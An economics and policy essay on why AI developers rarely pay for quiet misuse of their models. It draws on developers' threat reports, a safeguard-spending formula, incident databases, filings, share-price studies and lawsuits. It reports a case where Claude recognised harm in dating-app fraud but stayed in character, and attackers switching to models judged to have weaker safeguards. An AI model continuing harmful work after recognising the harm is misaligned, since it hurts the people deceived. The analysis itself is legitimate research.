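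Reading single conversations would not have exposed the fraud, since each looked like ordinary companion role-play and the fraud lay in how the apps sold it. Customers had even less evidence. The studio told the personas never to admit to being automated, and it mixed in paid workers, roughly one for every three personas, who could appear on live video. A different company's model suggested replies for the workers to send. A suspicious customer who saved every message could have had text from Claude, another model and a human being, all presented as romance.

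### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI has found similar hidden evidence. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users had ChatGPT write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they thought about staying hidden. People who saw the users' social media posts would not have seen those work reports.

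In October OpenAI reported on a fake research centre that Russians were running in Latin America. The centre had hired local people who apparently believed in the research and wrote much of what it published (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Readers were unlikely to work out which chatbot the Russians used if even the centre's staff didn't know who employed them.

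Misuse occasionally leaves a trace outside the logs. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An investigator with one of those messages could have asked OpenAI about the address, but would have needed to suspect ChatGPT already or be willing to ask every developer in turn. Even then, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, the attacker might have used other models at other stages.

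Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are scams and covert influence campaigns, while Anthropic's September report also covers biology, conventional weapons and surveillance. This difference is not enough evidence to conclude that weapons engineers prefer Claude. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence that its platform may have been misused for biological weapons. Other developers may have had no such cases, not looked for them, or found some and not disclosed them, and outsiders can't tell which.

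### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

An attacker appears in a developer's threat report only if they use that developer's model, get caught, and leave enough evidence for an investigation, and the case is interesting enough to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so counting them reveals little about how much misuse there is.

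The attribution gap is also a share of harms, while these reports mostly count accounts or operations. Some operations did no known damage, while others hurt thousands of people. The reports necessarily omit harms that nobody has traced, which are the ones that matter for the gap. If a developer publishes twice as many cases, it may have detected a larger share of the same amount of misuse, or the same share of twice as much.

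Developers could still use tips from partners to estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose the tips lead to 40 abusive accounts, 10 of which the developer's own tools had already flagged. The tools then seem to catch about a quarter of abusers, so if they have flagged 200 accounts altogether, the true number is nearer 800. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate will probably be too low, because attackers careful enough to evade the tools are likely to evade the partners as well.

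A developer could also review a slice of its traffic systematically. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. If Anthropic also published how many of the worrying efforts its normal monitoring had already flagged, outsiders could roughly estimate how often that monitoring misses such efforts by this group, though not by criminals or lone attackers.

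A direct estimate of the attribution gap would have to start from the harm, which neither method does. Researchers could draw a random sample of break-ins that professionals have investigated, and send the attackers' internet addresses, domains and email accounts to every large developer. If the developers found matches and confirmed that their models had helped in 50 of the break-ins, and the original investigators had named the model in five of those, the gap among those cases would be 90%. Private copies of open-weight models, deleted logs and resold accounts would produce no match, so the figure for all AI-aided break-ins would probably be higher.

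Some of the necessary cooperation exists. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of their data for its yearly study of data breaches. This put the two kinds of evidence in one publication, but it did not match individual break-ins to individual accounts.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to publish

A developer that reports misuse exposes itself to blame. The dating-app studio used several companies' models, and Anthropic told those companies privately, but its report names only Claude. Readers could easily conclude that Claude is the model scammers use, when the report shows that Anthropic looked for misuse and published what it found.

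The reports can also help people who sue. Anthropic writes of one Chinese surveillance case that Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention". In a few of the dating-app conversations, the model's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character anyway. Without the report, a lawyer for one of those customers would have had to find out that Claude was involved and then obtain these facts from the company through a court. Even an unpublished investigation creates a record that the company knew about a problem on a certain date.

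Disclosing weak safeguards might also help attackers choose which models to try. Anthropic has reported, for example, that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

Anthropic, however, says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Disclosure also has practical benefits. Published addresses and domains help other companies block the same attackers, and companies that share information tend to receive some in return. The Kenyan account, for example, came to light through OpenAI.

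A developer's disclosures of misuse can also advertise its products. Anthropic reports that in one theft from a software company's customers, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. That is alarming to a security officer, but a manager who wants an agent to do office work may take it as evidence that agents are capable. Anthropic also stresses that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which suits a company able to run them.

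The cases may still be true. Microsoft's work on the hotel attacks supports part of the GTG-20006 account, and Anthropic published technical details of several operations that other investigators can check. They can't check what happened inside Claude, and must rely on Anthropic for that. The report does at least include failures that would not appear in a pure advertisement, such as a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that Claude helped to build. The system runs on local models, so banning the builder's account did not stop it.

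GTG-1002 ought to be a good test of which incentives are stronger. The attackers broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries, and Anthropic itself publicly named the model they had used. Anthropic then published more, giving the campaign a prominent place in the June 2026 study and reporting in September that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A company badly hurt by the first disclosure would probably have become more cautious. This is only indirect evidence that the disclosure did not hurt Anthropic badly, since it may have lost some customers and won others, or decided that publishing was worth the loss.

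The form of the disclosure may have limited the damage to Anthropic. Guru and colleagues describe the targets of GTG-1002 only in general terms, and the September report likewise refers to "an airline" or "an energy company". There is good reason to withhold names, since naming victims could hurt them again. But as a result, the public can connect Claude to a kind of attack, while a passenger or customer whose data the attackers took still can't connect Claude to their own loss. Anthropic says it contacted victims in some of the criminal cases, but those organisations decided whether to tell the people whose records they held.

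## How weak tracing changes what a developer will spend

A passenger who never learns that Claude helped someone steal their data won't sue Anthropic or tell friends to avoid it, so Anthropic avoids the cost of that reaction. According to premise 5 of the argument, developers set their spending on safeguards largely by the penalties they expect, so savings like this should lead them to spend too little on preventing quiet misuse. A short calculation can show the size of this shortfall for a developer that cares only about its own costs, but it can't show whether real developers behave that way.

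### The formula

Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on safeguards against one type of failure. Three other quantities matter.

- H is the harm to expect in a year if the developer spends nothing. "Expect" means weighting each possible harm by its probability, so a 1-in-100 chance of a $500m loss counts as $5m. H includes only harm that attackers couldn't have done with other tools.
- k describes how hard the harm is to prevent. Every k dollars of spending cuts the remaining harm to about 37% of what it was.
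- a is the share of the harm that comes back to the developer as a cost. For that to happen, somebody has to trace the harm to its model, and then somebody has to charge the developer for it, for example by suing or by taking their business elsewhere.

After the developer has spent x, the harm still to expect is H·e^(−x/k), where e is the constant 2.718. The first few million do the most good, since a sensible developer closes the worst holes first. It pays for the safeguards and for its share of the remaining harm, so its total cost is

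x + a·H·e^(−x/k)

One more dollar of safeguards lowers the expected penalty by (a·H/k)·e^(−x/k) dollars. As long as that is more than a dollar, spending more saves money. The developer stops when the saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, and solving for x at that point gives

x = k·ln(a·H/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a·H is no larger than k, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the developer spends nothing.

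### An invented example

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, so all the figures are made up. Let k be $10m for both types of failure. Without safeguards, visible failures would do $100m of harm a year, and the developer would bear 90% of it. Quiet misuse would do ten times as much harm, but the developer would bear only 2% of it.

| | Visible failures | Quiet misuse |
|---|---|---|
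| Harm without safeguards (H) | $100m | $1,000m |
| Share that comes back to the developer (a) | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| What the developer spends (x) | $22.0m | $6.9m |
| Harm that remains | $11m | $500m |
| What it would spend if it bore all the harm | $23.0m | $46.1m |

The developer spends three times as much on visible failures as on quiet misuse, though visible failures do a tenth of the harm. Its spending on visible failures is nearly right, and almost all of the shortfall is in its spending on quiet misuse. It would spend equally on the two only if *a* for quiet misuse rose to 0.09, and it would spend nothing on quiet misuse if *a* fell to 0.01.

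Because of the logarithm, spending falls much less steeply than the penalty. A developer that pays for a fiftieth of the quiet harm still spends about a seventh of the right amount. Substituting the developer's chosen x into H·e^(−x/k) gives a remaining harm of k/a, which doesn't depend on H. If quiet misuse threatened $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, the developer would spend more and still leave $500m. Doubling a to 0.04 would halve the remaining harm.

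The example probably makes the developer look better than it should by using the same k for both types. Patient attackers are likely to be harder to stop than people looking for screenshots. If k for quiet misuse were $20m, the developer would spend nothing to prevent it, while a developer that bore all the harm would spend $78.2m.

### Safeguards that serve both purposes

A safeguard such as refusal training can reduce both visible failures and quiet misuse, but the calculation so far has left out this overlap. Suppose each dollar spent on visible failures reduces quiet misuse as much as 50 cents spent directly on quiet misuse. If the developer spends x on visible failures and y on quiet misuse alone, the remaining quiet harm is now H·e^(−(y + x/2)/k).

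The developer's cheapest choice is to spend about $25.3m on visible failures and nothing specifically on quiet misuse. The spending on visible failures also prevents so much quiet harm that the first dollar aimed at the rest would save only 56 cents. Expected quiet harm falls from $500m to about $282m, even though the developer's total spending on safeguards falls from $28.9m to $25.3m. Someone who saw only the budget might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the developer's most serious problem had got worse, because the developer had stopped spending on it.

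If every dollar counted fully against both visible failures and quiet misuse, the developer would spend $24.0m and quiet harm would fall to $91m. The bias toward visible failures therefore does less damage when the two defences overlap more. Some damage remains even with full overlap, because a developer that bore the cost of all the harm would reduce quiet harm to about $9m, compared with $10m at half overlap.

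Nobody knows how large the overlap is, and it surely differs between safeguards. The kind of refusals that prevent embarrassing screenshots also stopped most of the Iranian spyware builder's blunt requests, but they were less effective once that user disguised the work.

### Measured tasks and traceable food

Economists have studied a similar bias in workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides one pool of attention among tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If an important task can't be measured, the employer can do best by paying a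 flat wage, even if it could measure another task perfectly.

The hypothetical developer has no fixed pool of resources. It can always find another dollar to spend if doing so saves more than a dollar, so spending on visible failures takes nothing away from quiet misuse. The example therefore shows underspending on quiet misuse but no diversion of resources from it, which would require a limit on money, staff or computing power. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives a reason to think such limits are real: a developer that moves computing power and capital from building better models to safety may lose ground to rivals that don't.

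The results can be worse when the safeguard budget is limited. Suppose the developer has $20m for safeguards this year and bears only 45% of visible harm. It spends $14.1m on visible failures and $5.9m on quiet misuse. Then newspapers start covering every embarrassing screenshot, and the share doubles to 90%. The developer moves about $3.5m from quiet misuse to visible failures. Visible harm falls from $25m to $17m, but quiet harm rises from $552m to $780m, so the extra publicity raises total harm from $577m to $797m.

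An employer who noticed this problem could pay less for the measured task. Nobody can adjust a developer's market feedback this way, because thousands of customers and journalists react separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, is more practical. A developer could give its misuse investigators a separate budget that the team dealing with screenshots couldn't draw on after bad press. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when work on it makes the unmeasured one easier, as it does here when safeguards overlap.

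The effect of tracing is clearer in research on food. After *E. coli* turned up in American spinach, Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, modelled a supply chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers in which either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. In this model, better traceability raises liability costs for both, which gives them a reason to supply safer food. Safety declines as the number of farms and marketers grows. In the model in *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?* (Starbird and Amanor-Boadu, 2006), a supplier's expected cost depends partly on the share of a failure's cost that falls on suppliers.

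A chatbot's supply chain can be just as long, as when the dating-app studio bought access through resellers and used several developers' models. But someone with food poisoning suspects the food, while the owner of a hacked firewall has no similar reason to suspect a chatbot. Pouliot and Sumner also assume that improvements in traceability come from outside the farms and marketers, whereas an AI developer influences its own traceability by deciding how long to keep logs and what to publish.

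### Harm that a developer doesn't pay for even when people trace it

A company may also spend too little because the harm could exceed everything it owns, a problem that is easy to confuse with weak tracing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since they can't lose more than they have. In Shavell's other example, an electric utility with $100m in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only its $100m, so it may build a plant it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

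Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies similar reasoning to AI developers. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his example of a cyberattack in which a malicious user of an Anthropic model does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt the company, since the damage is more than six times its value. Ball argued that because a catastrophe may be "lights out" for any developer, there is "little incentive" to avoid one if doing so has real costs today.

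Baker agrees about the structure of the problem but thinks that "little incentive" is too vague, because the incentive can be calculated. Suppose the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, and a company worth $800 billion goes bankrupt once it owes $400 billion. The expected harm to society is then $500m, and the company's expected loss is $40m. Baker's model, in which extra spending does less and less good, has the company spend $13.3m, when the full harm would justify $35.2m. Both figures fit the formula above with k at about $8.7m. (Baker puts the harm that remains at $122m, where the formula gives about $109m.)

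So a company that expects to bear about a twelfth of the harm spends more than a third of the right amount, which supports Baker's objection. Ball's worry still applies to the outcome, because the expected harm is far more than the $8.7m that would remain if the company bore all of it.

Both writers assume that everyone knows whose model the attacker used. If the chance of this becoming known were only one in five, the company's expected loss would fall to $8m. That is less than k, so the company would spend nothing.

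Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* shows that weak tracing and limited assets affect a company's precautions differently. Weak tracing reduces the expected penalty for every accident in the same proportion, while limited assets cap the penalties for large accidents without changing those for small ones. The cap especially weakens the incentive to take precautions that, like lifeboats, make an accident less deadly but no less likely. A company that either disaster would bankrupt gains nothing by reducing a $5 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one. Such a developer would still have some reason to pay for classifiers that make an attack less likely, but none to pay for monitoring that could only end an attack early.

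Better tracing wouldn't lift the cap. Friedman proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. This would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. But Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found any developer liable, so it can't make up for weak tracing. Shavell suggests compulsory insurance, among other remedies, but warns that it can backfire when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because a fully insured company has less to lose from carelessness.

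A developer can also avoid paying for misuse because the victims aren't its customers. Investigators linked Claude to the theft of Mexican government data, but the taxpayers in those records had no contract with Anthropic to cancel. Unless Anthropic's customers left on their behalf, the taxpayers would have had to sue under tort law, which the guest on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes as covering basically any civil wrong that isn't a breach of contract. Governments sometimes deliberately block such suits. Ball's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites liability waivers for COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, where the manufacturer is easy to identify.

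In the formula, a combines the share of harm that investigators trace with the share of traced harm that the developer pays for. The 0.02 for quiet misuse might mean that investigators trace a tenth of the harm and the developer pays for a fifth of that tenth. If so, perfect tracing would raise a to 0.2 and spending to $30.0m, still well short of $46.1m.

### Scaling up the penalty

If a developer pays for only one harm in fifty, a court could make it pay fifty times the damage in that one case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, as the typical solution when some wrongdoers escape. Multiplying each payment by 1/a, where a is the share of harms the developer pays for, cancels the a in the formula, so the hypothetical developer would spend the full $46.1m on preventing quiet misuse.

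But the court would have to know a, and nobody has measured the attribution gap. If the true share were 4% and the court still multiplied by 50, the developer would pay for twice the harm its model did. Large multiples can also exceed what a developer is able to pay, since a $20 billion theft would produce a $1 trillion bill. Only a court or a legislature can deliberately scale up a penalty to account for untraced thefts, whereas a customer who leaves over one data theft is reacting to that theft alone.

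The penalty might also further reduce *a*, the share of harm that anyone traces. Developers find much of the known misuse themselves, and because each case they publish could cost them fifty times the harm, they might look less hard or delete logs sooner. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own products, and calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before harm occurs.

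Another option is to charge developers only when they have been careless, roughly as negligence law does. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that negligence suits general-purpose AI models better than other kinds of liability. In Shavell's model, negligence gives companies a sharper incentive, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing even if an accident follows. Suppose courts set proper care at what the invented developer would spend if it bore all the harm. For visible failures, the developer would spend the extra $1m to avoid an expected penalty of $10m. For quiet misuse, it would have to spend another $39m to avoid the same $10m, so it would stay careless. With this formula, the rule produces the right spending only when a is above about 0.37, however large the harm.

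Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add that even this advantage disappears if a careless defendant can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. OpenAI might have tried this defense if someone had sued it over the Las Vegas explosion.

### Rare catastrophes and concern for victims

The value of a can differ greatly between kinds of quiet misuse. Suppose that $900m of the $1,000m comes from routine break-ins, for which a is still 0.02, and the other $100m comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Investigators would pursue a catastrophe much harder, so let a be 0.9 for it. The expected penalty for quiet misuse is now $18m plus $90m, which is more than the $90m for visible failures. If the same safeguards worked against both kinds of quiet misuse, the developer would spend $23.8m on them, and the bias toward visible failures would be gone.

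If the catastrophe and routine break-ins needed different safeguards, the developer would spend $22.0m on preventing the catastrophe and only $5.9m on preventing break-ins. This assumes the developer has enough money to cover the whole loss from the catastrophe. A developer that could lose at most $10 billion would face an expected penalty of $9m for the catastrophe and would spend nothing on preventing it.

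Developers may also care about harm that they will never pay for. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy work up to a point and will do some without extra pay, and many people who work on AI safeguards presumably want them to work. Even a little concern would change the result in the example. If the developer counted each dollar of harm to other people as a loss of just under eight cents to itself, on top of any penalty, it would spend about $22.8m on each type of failure.

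Some developers spend heavily on preventing severe misuse that has brought them no penalty so far. This could reflect fear of a catastrophe that would be traced to them, or concern for victims. A developer driven only by fear would spend a lot on stopping biological weapons and little on stopping break-ins that nobody traces, while one that cared about victims would spend on both.

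## Whether investors, customers and courts respond to AI harms

According to Premise 3, markets penalise a developer *only* for failures they can connect to it. We need data to tell whether they normally penalise a developer once it is publicly linked to a failure, and whether they also penalise developers for one another's failures.

### How a harm gets into a database

Most of the research draws on three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and AIAAIC, a volunteer-maintained repository. All three depend heavily on news coverage. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that, until November 2024, the monitor used a service that detects events in news articles.

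A harm appears in one of these collections under a developer's name only if somebody notices it and suspects that AI played a part, a journalist writes about it, and the coverage names the developer. If the owner of a hacked firewall notices the break-in but never suspects that a chatbot was involved, the break-in won't be in the data.

The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026, ranging from impersonation to rent-setting software. For comparison, the study of banned Claude accounts covered 832 from a single year. Many of those users may have harmed nobody, but most of the misuse developers detect probably never becomes a news story.

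Even when misuse makes the news, the company behind the AI system often goes unnamed. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three collections into 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Malicious use accounted for 3,828 of them (43%), and for 1,706 of those the records list no company that provided or deployed the AI system.

That 45% is a rough proxy for the attribution gap, and it is probably too low. It leaves out every harm in which nobody suspected AI, and a case counts as named if the coverage identifies the platform that ran the system, even if the underlying model came from elsewhere. A smaller error pushes the figure up, because investigators sometimes know a name that journalists don't, as they presumably did after the Palm Springs bombing.

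### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies listed in the United States have to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead people. Their filings are therefore a rough guide to which harms they expect to cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and had Claude models sort AI incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare what the company said before and after.

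In half of these incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after. Companies' filings covered the type of risk in 67% of "system failures", such as chatbots that give false answers and driver-assistance software that crashes cars. They covered it in 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information environment and concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

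Only some kinds of quiet misuse belong with the 2%, even though the victims of quiet misuse are also strangers to the company. Disinformation and surveillance do belong there, since companies never disclosed the type of risk in 62 of 64 such incidents. For fraud and scams, that share was only 42%, and cyberattacks and weapons are among the risks that companies disclose most. Only one company in the sample warned at the end of 2022 that AI might cause harm through cyberattacks or weapons, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026.

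So companies do warn shareholders about the kind of misuse the argument is mostly about. It is harder to tell whether they expect to pay for it. In most of the fraud cases, someone else had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues write that the harm rarely reaches the company. One reason is that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

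Many of the warnings are also too vague to reveal much about expected costs. When two models rechecked 94 incidents against the warnings matched to them, one classified 43 of the matches as based on a general remark about the company's AI or a warning about a different system. For instance, Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as covering Bing Chat's false statements.

Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, while 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies' lawyers seem to have responded far more to AI's general reputation than to their own products' failures. This fits Anthropic's warning about "any frontier AI" and is weak evidence against the word "only" in premise 3.

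A company's filings may change little even after a very public failure. In April 2026, hackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta revised the relevant warning in its next report but added nothing about this type of risk.

These results exclude the most relevant companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had listed shares. The databases connect OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Misuse makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those that could be compared, or about 150 cases. Five companies account for 76% of the comparison, and four of them are so large that a single incident would seldom matter to shareholders.

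Relying on news reports probably makes disclosure look more common than it is. Nearly all of the 1,901 incidents are linked to a prominent company, and those are the harms most likely to hurt a company's business. If the sample included harms that nobody had traced to a company, the undisclosed half would presumably grow. Filings also contain only what companies report, so a company might have lost a great deal of business over an incident and never mentioned it.

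### What share prices can and can't show

Share prices ought to be a more direct test, because investors lose money when they misjudge a company. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 to build daily indexes of news about four kinds of risk, including malicious use. Shen estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each index, then checked whether highly sensitive shares earned different returns in the following month.

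Shen found no statistically significant investor response to malicious use in any of 30 regression estimates. Shen also compared portfolios of high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity shares in 75 ways and found a significant difference in five. Chance alone would produce seven or eight on average at the threshold used.

This result is almost no evidence about whether investors punish a developer whose model helps a criminal. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a scandal that would halve its value. Investors will pay slightly less for its shares, and the price will halve if the scandal happens. But somebody who owns shares in a thousand companies hardly notices one scandal, and so doesn't demand a higher average return for that risk. Investors demand extra return for risks that would hit many of their companies at once, because diversifying doesn't protect them. Shen tested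 for this second kind of risk. Share prices could fall sharply every time investigators exposed a developer, and Shen's estimates for malicious use would still be zero.

The test may also have missed a market-wide effect. The malicious-use index combines jailbreaks with drone warfare in Ukraine and political deepfakes, which may affect different companies. The shares that Shen ranked as most sensitive to the index were slightly less sensitive to it in the following month than those ranked lowest. Such noise biases the result toward zero. The newspaper's choice of stories, if anything, biases it away from zero, because investors are most likely to know about misuse that the *Wall Street Journal* covers.

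(Shen did find a higher return for shares that were sensitive to "misinformation" news, but the peaks in that index mostly reflected AI laws and policy announcements. Labels in this kind of research need some care.)

Event studies come closer to premise 3. They measure how a company's share price moves in the days around a piece of bad news, usually after subtracting the movement the wider market would predict. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. So investors respond to at least some AI failures when they know which company's service failed. But the study covered services that went wrong, not services that criminals used successfully.

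Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a much larger average loss of 21.04%, based on five American firms. Four firms losing 5% each and one losing 85% would produce about the same average, so I wouldn't use the figure to predict what an incident would cost another firm.

Their other figure is a 0.13% loss over three days across the wider financial industry. Some of the penalty therefore spread to firms that had no incident, but their loss was less than a hundredth of the loss at firms that had one. If AI developers were similar, which is very uncertain, the word "only" would make the premise slightly false, though it would be nearly right in practice.

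*Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which Allmendinger and colleagues also cite, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. One explanation is that investors had already allowed for the risk in the share price, in which case a small fall on the day doesn't mean the total penalty was small. Another is that the disclosing companies are mostly very large, and a chatbot scandal would cost Alphabet a smaller share of its value than it would cost a start-up. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies account for 87% of disclosed incidents.

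When a break-in becomes public, the company that was broken into usually bears the loss. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found that companies' share prices fell between the day before they reported a serious cyber incident and five trading days after the report, with larger falls at smaller companies. If an attacker had used Claude or ChatGPT for the break-in, the victim's shareholders would have borne the loss and the developer's investors would have had nothing to react to, which is the situation premise 3 describes.

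Event studies can only measure public events involving a named company, so all of these results overstate the average cost of a harm. If a traced incident reduced a developer's value by 1% and investigators traced one harm in 50, the average cost per harm would be 0.02% of that value.

### Lawsuits, fines and compensation

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what followed 1,060 incidents AIAAIC recorded before December 2024. They listed possible responses using a sample of cases, then had GPT-4 Turbo read the summaries and linked articles for all 1,060. "AI companies" here includes firms that merely use AI in their business.

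| What followed | Incidents | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 541 (51%) | AI companies (489) |
| An investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and other government bodies (220) |
| Legal action | 176 (16.6%) | Affected users (84) |
| A penalty | 114 (10.75%) | Regulators and other government bodies (101) |
| A change to the AI system's design | 112 (10.6%) | AI companies (109) |
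| Compensation | 65 (6.13%) | AI companies (53) |

These incidents were all publicly reported, yet in nine out of ten, the coverage mentioned no penalty for anyone. This counts against the expectation that visible failures will be penalized. The most common response by far was a statement to the press.

Most of the penalties were public feedback. A government body imposed them in 101 incidents, which leaves only 13, or about 1% of all incidents, and some of those have little to do with AI developers. For example, a German magazine fired its editor-in-chief for publishing an interview that AI had made up. The penalties also include those against people who misused AI, such as a Massachusetts man whom police arrested for cyberstalking. Developers therefore faced penalties for somebody else's misuse in fewer than 10.75% of incidents, and perhaps in far fewer.

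Compensation is closer to market feedback, since companies often pay it to settle private lawsuits. But most of the examples Xiao and colleagues give concern how a company treated people through its own product, rather than what criminals did with it. DoorDash paid $2.5m over misleading tipping practices, and a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete had damaged his reputation.

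The victims of quiet misuse are mostly people who never used the model. In Xiao and colleagues' data, affected non-users took legal action in 27 incidents, about one in 40, though not all of them were victims of misuse. Affected users did so three times as often. A user at least knows which product to complain about and usually has a record of the conversation. The 27 incidents show that third parties can file claims, but not that those claims succeed. Xiao and colleagues also found that cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties.

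These percentages are too high as estimates for all AI harms because they rely on news reports, which leave out untraced harms that can't lead to a penalty for the developer. If AIAAIC had recorded only a tenth of the harms, and nobody paid for the rest, the 10.75% would fall to about 1.1%. Slow courts and confidential settlements push the percentages down, since some of the 1,060 incidents will have led to payments that the articles don't mention. The coding also adds some noise. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked, so the 6.13% isn't accurate to two decimal places.

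*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with the same difficulties. It used GPT-5-mini to extract every response mentioned in the coverage of 9,705 entries from the three databases, and the model found no response for 29% of the entries. The study also extended an existing list of safety measures, because the list had no separate categories for much of what happens after an incident, including lawsuits, market restrictions and companies' denials.

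Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, generally the first that the database lists. An article from the week of a scandal can't mention a lawsuit filed a year later, so the study will undercount slow penalties. It will also overcount promises, because the researchers recorded what people announced without checking whether they did it.

They also point out that fines and lawsuits reach the press more easily than retraining or changes to monitoring. This complicates the argument about quiet misuse, because a developer that found evidence of a spy in its logs and spent millions on better classifiers without telling anyone would look the same in this data as one that did nothing.

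### What business customers mind about

Large customers may have more influence on developers than courts do, because they can take their money elsewhere without proving anything. Two studies of how AI failures harm the companies that deploy AI seem to conflict. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported chatbot failures, found damage to the deploying company's reputation in almost 90% of incidents and legal liability in just over 10%. But 975 executives surveyed by the business services firm EY, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual sales, reported reputational damage and legal problems less often than other kinds of harm, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025). Nearly every company that had introduced AI had lost some money on it at first, often because of compliance failures, flawed outputs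 or bias.

Both findings can be right. *RealHarm* counts failures that became public, and a chatbot failure usually becomes public because it is embarrassing. The executives answered anonymously and could include losses that no journalist heard about. The same type of company appears mainly worried about its image in *RealHarm* but mainly to have lost money in the executives' answers. This difference is a reason for caution about the other evidence in this section that relies on news reports.

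The survey fits the view that businesses care about failures in their own deployments and not about harm to strangers. An insurance company choosing a model for its claims department wants to know whether the model will misread a claim or leak a customer's medical records. If a spy uses the same model to steal from a ministry in another country, the claims department works as well as before. Contracts tend to reinforce this, because a buyer can negotiate for the developer to cover the buyer's losses, but the ministry isn't part of that negotiation. However, the executives EY surveyed were describing their own losses, so their answers can't show that they would ignore other people's.

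Some buyers may nonetheless pay extra for a supplier with a reputation for safety. They can't inspect a model's training, so they may judge how a developer will handle their data by how it deals with criminals. They may also dislike being associated with a disreputable supplier. SpaceX's warning of "user or advertiser backlash" over Grok's exploitative images implies a similar concern, since the people in the images may not be Grok's customers and the images don't directly harm advertisers.

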